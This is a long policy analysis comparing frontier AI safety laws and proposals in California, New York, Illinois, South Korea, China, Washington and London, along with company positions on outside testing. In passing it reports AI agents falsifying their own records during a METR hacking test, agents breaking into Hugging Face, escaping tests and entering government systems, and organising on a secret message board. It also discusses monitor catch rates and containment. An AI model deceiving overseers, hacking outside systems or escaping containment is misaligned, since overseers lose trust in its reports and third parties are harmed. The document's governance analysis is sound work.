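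The Hugging Face break-in was the first prominent test of SB 53's reporting rules. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

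This follows from the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers theft of a model's weights and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but the break-in killed nobody and did not do $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This is reportable if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

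The last category arguably applied. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own records, and the exclusion for tests of deception may not have covered this test, which was meant to measure hacking. But the developer is the first to judge whether its model's deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it has reasons to conclude that the deception did not. A rule requiring reports of any unauthorised access to outside systems would leave less room for interpretation.

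Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. It would also have required yearly third-party audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener has an interest in defending the bill, but an auditor with a legal mandate might at least have examined the questions that OpenAI excluded from METR's investigation, such as whether its safeguards had worked.

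*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, reviews SB 53 a year after its passage. It describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but they want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Both belong to the "verify" half of the scheme. They also identify basic choices that will shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Several people who worked on the report have since joined organisations with a stake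 in these choices: one writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser is at OpenAI.

There is little public evidence about how well companies comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The Office of Emergency Services must publish aggregated information about incident reports from 2027. Regular incident reporting was uncommon to begin with. A Stanford University group found it at only three of the 13 companies it studied, according to CalMatters (2025).

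### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which could build more expertise than an attorney general who gets involved only when suing. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for independent audits in both California and New York, but neither final law requires them.

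Summaries disagree about New York's thresholds. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement that computing for the model cost more than $100 million, and gives a catastrophe threshold of 100 people instead of California's 50. Both figures appear to come from the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, before it amended the Act to follow California's wording more closely.

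Illinois became the first state to require an independent audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to examine its compliance with the Act and its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, report every departure from the law and make recommendations. The developer must send the audit report to state officials and publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving it.

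*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. This is a real but limited advance, because the audit checks whether the developer complies with a framework that the developer wrote itself. If Alder, the imaginary company described earlier, promised to test its models only for biological dangers, an auditor could confirm that it had kept its promise and say nothing about hacking. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, but the auditor may still want to be hired again.

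The delay until 2028 gives auditors time to train staff and agree on methods. It also means that, for about 18 months after the signing, developers can release many new models without an audit. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers could hold a trial audit before audits become mandatory.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it deals with labelling AI-generated content and with "high-impact" uses such as medicine and hiring, but one article covers the most computationally demanding AI systems. The government's decree limits that article to systems that reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. California also uses a compute threshold, but combines it with revenue rather than a judgement about risk.

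A company that meets these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can demand records and inspect a company's premises if it suspects a violation or receives a complaint, and it can order the company to correct or stop the violation. The Act does not require an outside evaluator to test the model.

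South Korea's fines are too small to deter a frontier developer. A company that neglects its risk assessment is fined only if it also defies an order from the ministry, and the maximum is 30 million won. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. An order to stop a violation could cost a company far more than the fine, but a foreign developer with few users in the country might simply withdraw.

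### China's filings and security assessments

In China the state checks AI services before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and its local offices review the filing and can test the service. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

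Whether a service needs an assessment depends on how it could affect public opinion, regardless of the model's training compute or the company's size. A modest chatbot may need the same assessment as the country's most capable model. This keeps small models from slipping below a threshold, but it divides the regulator's attention among hundreds of services that pose little danger of catastrophe.

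A technical standard first issued in 2024 requires companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and commercial secrets. Reviewers sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of questions from a list it should not answer, and no more than 5% of questions from a list it should answer. The 5% limit discourages companies from passing by refusing everything.

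These tests are better suited to controlling content than to preventing catastrophe. A service that gave unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions would still pass. That failure rate might be tolerable for biased or inaccurate answers, but a model that helped with one in ten requests about biological weapons would be dangerous. The company may also do the assessment itself before the regulator reviews it.

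The Chinese regulator can stop a service from launching, which no American state can do under these laws. It also has strong access, because companies must cooperate with inspections and explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. The regulator is independent of the developers, but it answers to the same government whose political priorities shape the tests. Outside scientists have no formal role comparable to that of Europe's panel, and the public has few ways to check what the state does.

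China's 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers that offer no such service. They therefore don't apply to a model used only inside a company, or to one whose developer publishes the weights without running a service. Other Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data still apply. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI.

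### What the laws grade well and where checks are missing

The compute thresholds largely spare small developers. Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs so much that hardly any start-up will reach California's threshold by accident, and the revenue test exempts most of those that do from the heavier duties. Europe's lower threshold covers more models, but a provider can rebut the presumption if it is wrong.

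Above the threshold, developers' duties under these laws hardly increase for more powerful models. A model trained with 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and one trained with a hundred times as much carry the same statutory duties in California, New York and Illinois. SB 53 provides only that a developer's thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and European providers likewise set their own risk tiers under the code of practice. Stricter duties for more powerful models therefore still depend on the companies' own frameworks, which developers have often weakened. None of the six laws increases a developer's liability to victims with the capability of its model, and the American laws give injured people no right to sue under them.

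The American and South Korean laws would not cover the small distilled model described earlier, even if it matched its teacher at designing weapons. China would assess it if a company offered it to the public, though mainly for content. The Commission could designate it as having systemic risk, but someone would have to notice it first. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original compute. Removing the safety training from a Llama model for $200 uses far less than that.

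Outside checking is weakest before release. No law in the table guarantees that someone independent of both the developer and the state will test a frontier model before people use it, since even Europe's code lets a developer proceed if it cannot find an independent evaluator. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other civil society groups object that Europe's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much compute providers used and how their models performed in evaluations. Without that capacity, a developer that misreported either figure could avoid both the heavier duties and the check that would have exposed the misreporting.

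## Proposals in Washington and London

In Washington, President Trump has asked companies to check themselves, while members of Congress and outside groups have drafted rules that would put federal officials in charge. In London, a committee of MPs wants Britain to have legal powers over developers, which currently cooperate with its testers by choice.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

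On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses the document's other name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

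A news agency report, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), gives most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
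2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The outside auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company could therefore pass with a weak monitor that worked as designed. The auditor need not measure the model's abilities or judge whether the company should release it.

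Under the accord, each company finds its own auditor. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) points out that the accord names none. The accord also sets no terms for the auditor's pay or access. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the public might never learn of a bad result. Trump sounded doubtful about outside checks, telling reporters it was hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models.

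The accord contains little graduated responsibility. The same four layers apply to every frontier model, with no thresholds at which a company must do more. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models become more capable, but they would write those standards themselves.

The commitment is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public.

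A claimant could still cite the signed accord in court as evidence that leading developers regard outside audits as part of reasonable care. A company that advertised its compliance but never hired an auditor might also face a claim for deceiving its customers.

The document allows that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary route in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

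The administration does not rely on self-regulation alone. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Officials can therefore already keep some models from the public, but developers cannot know in advance what would lead them to do so.

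### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for a more predictable system: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared them in December 2026 and found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois, for example, could keep its yearly audits even if federal law required less.

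| Bill | Status | Who or what it covers | Can a developer release a model without permission? | Main checks and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | In the July version, developers that train above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with tests of revenue and spending for the next tier | Yes, unless the regulator blocks it | Federal evaluations; in the July version, a yearly independent audit at the next tier |
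| MONITOR Act | Proposal from Senator Adam Schiff | Advanced models | No | Federal evaluations before approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Frontier developers | Yes, unless the regulator blocks it | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The difference between blocking and approving a release matters most when the regulator is slow. If officials only have the power to block, a model goes out unless they find a problem in time, whereas under the MONITOR Act it waits until they approve it. An understaffed regulator would therefore let dangerous models through in the first system and hold back harmless ones in the second. The federal testing centre has a small budget, so either error is a realistic worry unless Congress also provides staff and money.

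Another weakness of the revised FRONTIER Act is that it sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator that wanted to block a model would have to explain why the model was dangerous, but could not cite a requirement that the developer had failed to meet. Developers would also find the decision harder to predict.

The SAFE AI Act is the most far-reaching proposal. Evaluators inside a company could see problems during training, when changing course is easier than after a launch. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That would need an agreed way to measure growth, and neither training compute nor pretraining loss is good enough alone. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, during which a company that released a model every two months could release nine.

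Several senators from both parties have also proposed holding the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

All these ideas are unlikely to succeed in the short term. When the companies signed the accord in September, Trump opposed federal legislation, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House task force's plans for AI obsolete. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to introduce it again. A discussion draft is at an even earlier stage, since its sponsors circulate it for comment before introducing a bill.

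### A hazard scale and federal examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, another American proposal, from November 2026, combines graduated responsibility with independent checks more directly than any of the bills. It names no author or issuing organisation, so it is hard to tell who would turn it into law or what interest they have in it.

Under the proposal, the government would define hazard levels and the safeguards each one requires, federal examiners would check that companies had those safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the hazard scale together. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and would have six months to publish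 it.

Under a government scale, companies would no longer set their own thresholds, which is the most important decision in today's frameworks. Two companies with equally dangerous models would have to meet the same requirements, and neither could weaken them by revising its own framework. Testing the scale against past incidents is a sensible precaution. If the Hugging Face break-in were rated at the lowest level, for example, the agencies would know that they had drawn the levels badly.

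Six months is a short time for work that experts disagree about so much. The agencies would have to decide, for example, whether a model that scores well on written virology tests belongs at the same level as one that has helped novices in a laboratory. They could publish a rough scale on time and revise it later, but mistakes in the first version would then determine which safeguards companies built first.

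A dedicated team of examiners would work inside each company developing the most advanced AI. The proposal compares them with the Pentagon staff who monitor weapons production in defence contractors' factories. They would have full access to facilities and models and would test whether the safeguards matched each model's risk. They would cover only national security, so they could not interfere with a chatbot's politics or a company's prices. This limit may reassure companies and their political allies, but it would exclude harms such as discrimination.

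The proposal's legal consequences are less complete and appear in a part about AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Such systems would need documented risk assessments and independent testing before deployment. Contractors would also have to tell the government about known risks, the limitations of their tests, and serious incidents. A company that knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs, or misrepresented its system's safety could face civil liability and penalties for the resulting harm. One aim is to close a gap in current law, under which protections written for makers of traditional military equipment can shield AI companies.

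The proposal is much vaguer about commercial models that the military does not use. Examiners are supposed to "identify and address" security risks, but the text does not specify whether they could stop a training run or postpone a release. The scheme is partly modeled on bank examiners, who have influence largely because their agency can issue orders. Without a similar power, an AI examiner could know more than any outsider does today and still be unable to stop a company from going ahead.

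### The ARI blueprint

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August 2026, is clearer about enforcement. It would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI in the past year. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which California's heavier duties can miss. The blueprint would still not cover a small company that distilled someone else's model, although ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a measure of capability.

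Covered developers would publish safety frameworks, as they already must in California, but the frameworks would have to meet federal minimum standards. Each would cover five risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- offensive hacking
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation, including foreign influence campaigns
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each risk, a developer would state how it tests its models, which results would make it respond, and when it would notify the government. Developers would thus have heavier duties for models with more dangerous capabilities, as in today's company frameworks, but a regulator would decide whether the thresholds and responses were good enough. The regulator could add risks to the list but not remove any.

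The regulator could raise the standards but not lower them. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of every developer at the next review. This would address the weakening that Zhu found in company frameworks. But it could also discourage developers from showing the government expensive safeguards, and a requirement that turned out to be pointless might be hard to repeal. ARI would allow simpler technical rules if safety science improves, as long as the public is no less safe.

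#### Two kinds of examination

ARI distinguishes between compliance, whether a developer follows its framework, and adequacy, whether the framework meets the federal standards. The Illinois audit covers only compliance. If Alder, the imaginary company from earlier sections, promised to check one session in 10,000 for signs of hacking and did so, an adequacy examiner could still object that this was far too few.

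Government examiners would do all of this work at the start, because ARI thinks no healthy market in private verification exists yet. One group would test models, and another would examine safety practices the way the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers could later take over compliance checks, one risk at a time, once officials had certified that enough accredited verifiers were available. When private verifiers first took over, a developer would choose one, and the government would do a separate examination. In a mature market, the developer would still choose one verifier, and the government would assign another. The government would always judge adequacy itself, and it would keep doing some of the other examinations so that its staff did not lose their skills.

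Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator. ARI also wants to cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer, with the cap depending on the size of the market, and to require verifiers and government examiners to rotate. A marked difference between two examinations would prompt a review, for example if Alder's chosen verifier found no problems and the government's found ten.

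#### Reports on automated research

The blueprint treats automated AI research as a special case because such research could make every other danger arrive sooner and move faster than the government's reviews. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter, and within four business days of a major change, much as public companies report to financial regulators. The reports would include the share of computing power that AI systems used for research without human direction, and the share of their output that people examined. If Alder's agents made 100,000 changes to its training code in a quarter and its staff examined 2,000 of them, Alder would report that people examined 2% of the output.

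A developer could not be penalised merely for telling the truth in these reports, though a false report would bring penalties. This protection reduces the incentive to avoid looking for dangers but does not remove it, because the findings could still lead to tighter reporting duties.

#### Emergency orders, lawsuits and state law

Senior officials named in the law could order a developer to stop training, internally using or releasing a model, or to recall one already in service. An order would take effect at once and expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If officials stopped Alder at 6 p.m. on a Friday, they would have until 6 p.m. on Monday to go to court. The order would then stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only with substantial evidence that severe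 harm was happening or imminent.

A developer that complied with the federal rules could still be sued under state law. States could also set stricter rules. A developer could use federal compliance to satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. For example, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, so a federal two-day deadline for the same incidents could satisfy its rule, but a 15-day deadline could not.

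The whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would force lawmakers to reconsider rules that AI progress may have made obsolete. But companies opposed to the rules would only need to persuade Congress not to act by that date, and the rules could lapse when models were far more capable than those they first covered.

### The British committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has 11 members from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties, published its report *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee can recommend laws and question ministers but cannot make the government act.

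The committee presents regulation partly as economic policy. It cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth, and calculates that the upper figure is worth £38 billion in extra annual output. It argues that Britain will get these benefits only if people and businesses trust AI enough to use it, and that agents escaping from tests and entering government systems have damaged that trust. This argument is plausible, but the estimates do not show how much a safety law would increase the use of AI.

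The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework. Several also exist in other countries' laws, including the lack of compulsory incident reports, safety evidence before release, and good protection for whistleblowers. Five of the gaps most directly affect who decides whether a model is safe.

Britain has no official definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and at present the companies' frameworks in effect decide this for everyone. The committee wants the government to decide instead, informed by scientists and accountable to Parliament. Scientists can estimate that a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, but they have no special authority to say that the public should accept that failure rate.

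**Access to models.** The committee praises the AI Security Institute's work but notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or disclosure of incidents. A legal right of access would make the institute more like Europe's AI Office, and the institute has the advantage of already having experienced testers. Its reach would still be limited, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could make access a condition of offering a model to British customers, but a company might then release the model there late or not at all.

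Britain does not require independent checks of AI companies' safety claims. The committee sees a commercial opportunity in such checks, since Britain could sell AI testing and assurance abroad. A large testing industry would ease the shortage of evaluators. But firms that depended on developers for their income could have the same conflict of interest that weakened credit ratings, so the law would need to say who chose and paid them.

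The committee finds too few controls on training, containment and the internal use of models before release. It wants authorities to be able to enforce containment, not just rely on a company's promise to keep its agents inside a test environment. British law could apply most easily to work done in Britain, such as Google DeepMind's research in London. It would be much harder to apply to an American company that trained and tested its models in the United States.

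No British authority has adequate powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model. The committee wants stronger safeguards for open-weight models before they are released. It is particularly concerned about cheap ones from China, which may become widespread in the British economy. A ban might keep these models out of banks and hospitals, but criminals could still download them.

#### A legal duty to prevent harm

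The committee doubts that Britain could fill these gaps with one kind of law. It sets out five approaches, each limited on its own, that may all be necessary: specific rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies when companies violate them, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

Specific rules and a general duty complement each other. A rule can require a developer to test whether its models help people make biological weapons, but lawmakers can write it only after they have recognised the danger. Under a general duty, the developer would also have to deal with dangers that no rule mentioned. If its staff saw AI agents organising on a secret message board, for example, the lack of a rule about message boards would not excuse it. A court or regulator would still have to decide how much prevention was enough,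 which is one reason to define acceptable risk first.

#### The government's position

The British government normally replies to select committees within two months, so its formal response is due by 18 January 2027. Until it replies, the main domestic questions remain open, including whether to give the AI Security Institute statutory access, make incident reports compulsory, create a power to stop models and impose a duty to prevent harm.

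The government has already partly accepted the committee's view of the danger. It published the letter from the institute's directors warning of the limits of current safety methods, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said publicly that AI could outpace human control. His call for global action fits the last of the committee's five approaches, but it gives the institute no new power in the UK, where compelling a developer to open its models would require an Act of Parliament.

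### When an examiner and a developer disagree

Suppose Alder has built a coding agent that will carry out a million tasks a day. Alder and an outside examiner agree, based on test results, that the agent attempts something harmful in about one task in a million and that Alder's monitors miss one attempt in five, so an attempt would get past them about once every five days. Alder expects most of these attempts to be trivial and considers the agent safe to release. The examiner thinks one of them could be another Hugging Face break-in, considers the agent unsafe, and wants Alder to wait for better monitors.

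More testing might not settle the matter, because the parties disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The outcome depends on who makes the final decision and on what Alder may do in the meantime.

| Proposal | Examiner | Who decides | Can Alder release the agent during the dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | An auditor that Alder found | Alder, overseen by its board committee | Yes |
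| FRONTIER Act | Federal evaluators or an independent auditor | The new regulator | Yes, unless the regulator blocks it |
| MONITOR Act | Federal evaluators | The new regulator | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside Alder | The new regulator | Yes, unless the regulator blocks it, but Alder may be liable |
| November 2026 framework | Federal examiners inside Alder | Unspecified for commercial models | Unspecified |
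| ARI blueprint | Government examiners at first | The regulator, or a court for an emergency order | No |
| British committee's approach | The AI Security Institute or another independent verifier | The government, under a new power to stop models | Yes, unless the government stops it |

Under the Joint Commitment, the board committee might side with the examiner, since its members are supposed to be independent of management. But the directors would know that a competitor could launch first. If they accepted Alder's view that the monitors were good enough, they could decide there was no problem to fix. Nobody outside the company would have to know the auditor had objected.

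A hazard scale like the one in the November framework could settle part of the dispute in advance. If the scale required monitors to catch 95% of harmful attempts by an agent at this hazard level, Alder's monitors, which catch 80%, would fail regardless of how dangerous Alder thought the agent was. But an examiner who couldn't stop the release would have to rely on the threat of penalties. These mainly target concealment and recklessness, and Alder has hidden nothing. The examiner's written warning might make the release look reckless after an accident, but that would help only if the penalties applied to commercial models.

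The SAFE AI Act would give Alder a financial reason to prevent accidents. If the agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could seek compensation from Alder even if Alder had not intended the break-in. Alder might then decide that waiting a month for better monitors was cheaper than risking a claim. Liability works well here because Alder could pay for the likely losses, but not for a catastrophe.

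The ARI blueprint protects the public best in this case, but mostly through its ordinary rules. The government would struggle to justify an emergency order, because incidents that are mostly trivial and happen once every five days are poor evidence of imminent severe harm. But it would not need an emergency order, because ARI wants development or deployment to halt while people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate. ARI's definition of deployment includes use inside the company, so Alder could not use the agent on its own code during the dispute.

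Under that rule, an overcautious examiner could delay a useful product for months, because ARI sets no deadline for settling an ordinary dispute. A time limit and a quick appeal to independent experts would reduce this risk without allowing Alder to go ahead in the meantime.

In Britain today, the AI Security Institute could warn Alder and perhaps publish its findings, but Alder could release the agent anyway. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments of safety differ. If ministers had the power to stop models, they could block the release in Britain and would have to defend the decision in Parliament. A duty to prevent harm would put pressure on Alder even if ministers did nothing, because the company would have to show that it had acted properly in releasing the agent after an expert told it to wait.

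## How AI companies and their critics have responded

The leading AI companies now mostly accept that outsiders should test their models, but they disagree about whether testing should be compulsory, who should do it, and what should happen when a model does badly. Some critics think compulsory checks would do more harm than good, while others expect checks without penalties to change little.

### What the companies would accept

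The least demanding position is voluntary testing by an outsider the company chooses. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia accepted this when they signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026. Meta had earlier declined to sign Europe's code of practice, which suggests that it is wary of detailed rules, even voluntary ones.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested in mid-September that companies test each other's models before release. He wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to take part, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Rivals have engineers and computing power that independent evaluators lack, and they have no reason to flatter a competitor. But a company that reports serious faults in a rival's model can expect the same treatment at its own next launch, so a small group might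 start approving every model. Early access would also show each company what the others were about to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, but those models were already on the market.

In September, OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which Rubio-Licht describes as requiring developers to bring outside evaluators into their development process. The version of the bill that Hashim, Irwin and Ford discussed in December would also let a regulator block dangerous models. OpenAI could support outside evaluation without supporting that power, so its endorsement is weak evidence that it would accept a regulator's decision to block one of its models.

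Dario Amodei of Anthropic also favours embedded evaluators. He wants companies to give them "employee-like access" so they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. But evaluators who checked only those commitments would have nothing to report if the company had promised too little.

Microsoft and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, come closest to accepting approval before release. Hassabis wants an industry-funded body to vet frontier models before they reach the public, and Microsoft wants governments to test the most advanced ones. Requiring a test differs from requiring approval, because a developer might still be free to release the model whatever the result.

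Developers of open-weight models have committed to less. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, and Mistral and Zhipu AI signed them but had published no safety framework by December 2025. Outsiders can test these companies' models freely after release, but by then nobody can recall the models. Any scheme for testing before release therefore needs these developers' cooperation more than that of most others. Musk's suggestion did include some of them.

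### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis set out his plan in a July 2026 essay, "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age". Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. ChinaTechNews.com's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026), drawing on an Axios interview, adds that the industry would pay for the body, technical experts would staff it, and the US government would oversee it. Hassabis argued that current cybersecurity risks are an early warning and that later models could bring more advanced cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities.

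His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that polices American brokerage firms. The firms fund it through fees, but it can fine them or expel them from the business. It has this power because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

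An AI body could easily copy this funding model. If five developers each paid $40 million a year, it would have $200 million, 20 times the budget of CAISSI, the federal testing centre. It could pay specialists more than a government office could, which would help with the shortage of evaluators.

Copying the enforcement would require a law. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic created a body by contract, it could discipline only companies that had agreed to join, and a member could leave when it expected a bad result. Congress could prevent companies from leaving by making membership a condition of releasing a frontier model. Government oversight would also need to be strong enough to be effective. An office with $10 million a year would struggle to supervise a body many times its size, funded by some of the richest companies in the world.

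FINRA is a better comparison for the proposed institution than for the work it would do. FINRA mostly supervises how firms behave and does not test every investment before a broker can sell it. Vetting each model before release is closer to approving a new drug, and it requires a standard for passing that nobody has yet agreed on.

FINRA's history also shows why the scope of such a body matters. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years while he ran an enormous fraud through the firm's investment-advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to inspect. An AI oversight body that vetted only models awaiting release could similarly rate a company well while AI agents caused problems inside it.

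Hassabis published his essay a month after the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Companies may prefer a standards body partly because they would know its tests in advance.

His proposal prompted talks among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about creating a body to test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht, citing a CNN report of 14 September, writes that the talks began before that month's alarm about AI safety, so they were not simply a reaction to it. At that point the companies were still discussing whether to create the body. Their agreement in principle is useful because they are the three major developers, but the hard decisions would be who sits on the board and what a failed test means.

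### Microsoft's case for compulsory testing

*AI Safety Can't Wait*, which Microsoft published in December 2026, puts less trust in the industry than Hassabis does. Microsoft wants three layers of testing. Companies would rigorously evaluate their own models, qualified third parties would assess them independently, and governments would test for the most consequential risks. Government testing before release would be compulsory for models at what Microsoft calls the "true frontier".

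Microsoft's reason for involving governments directly is that the most advanced models may have abilities nobody has seen before. Governments also hold expertise and sensitive data that private evaluators lack. For example, a tester checking whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon needs to know which of its answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is secret.

Of all the company proposals, Microsoft's comes closest to combining graduated responsibility with independent checks. Alder, the imaginary company from earlier sections, might need only its own tests for its first model. Its second might also go to a third party, and its third to government testers. But Microsoft would still have to explain how a model is assigned to the "true frontier", because rank alone is a poor guide to dangers that are already known.

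Microsoft wants "graduated boundaries" for autonomous AI research, with stronger safeguards and limits as autonomy, capability and risk increase. Staff could still use AI to help with research that people direct. The strictest limits would apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds successive, more capable AI systems without meaningful human oversight.

Regulators would need a way to tell whether people are directing the work. People direct it if Alder's researchers choose every experiment and its agents only write the code, but not if the agents choose the experiments, change the training code and start the next training run. Most cases would fall between these, and ARI's proposed quarterly figures on how much AI-written work people examine would give officials something to measure.

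Microsoft also wants legislators to create powers before the government needs them. If other AI capabilities became too consequential to leave to private decisions, the government could first demand more information, testing, safeguards and monitoring, or set conditions on deployment. If those steps were not enough, it could restrict access to computing power or permit "stronger public control". These powers resemble the reserve powers governments hold for other emergencies. They answer part of the objection that graduated schemes cannot stop anything, because a government could act without waiting for a new law, though it might still act too late.

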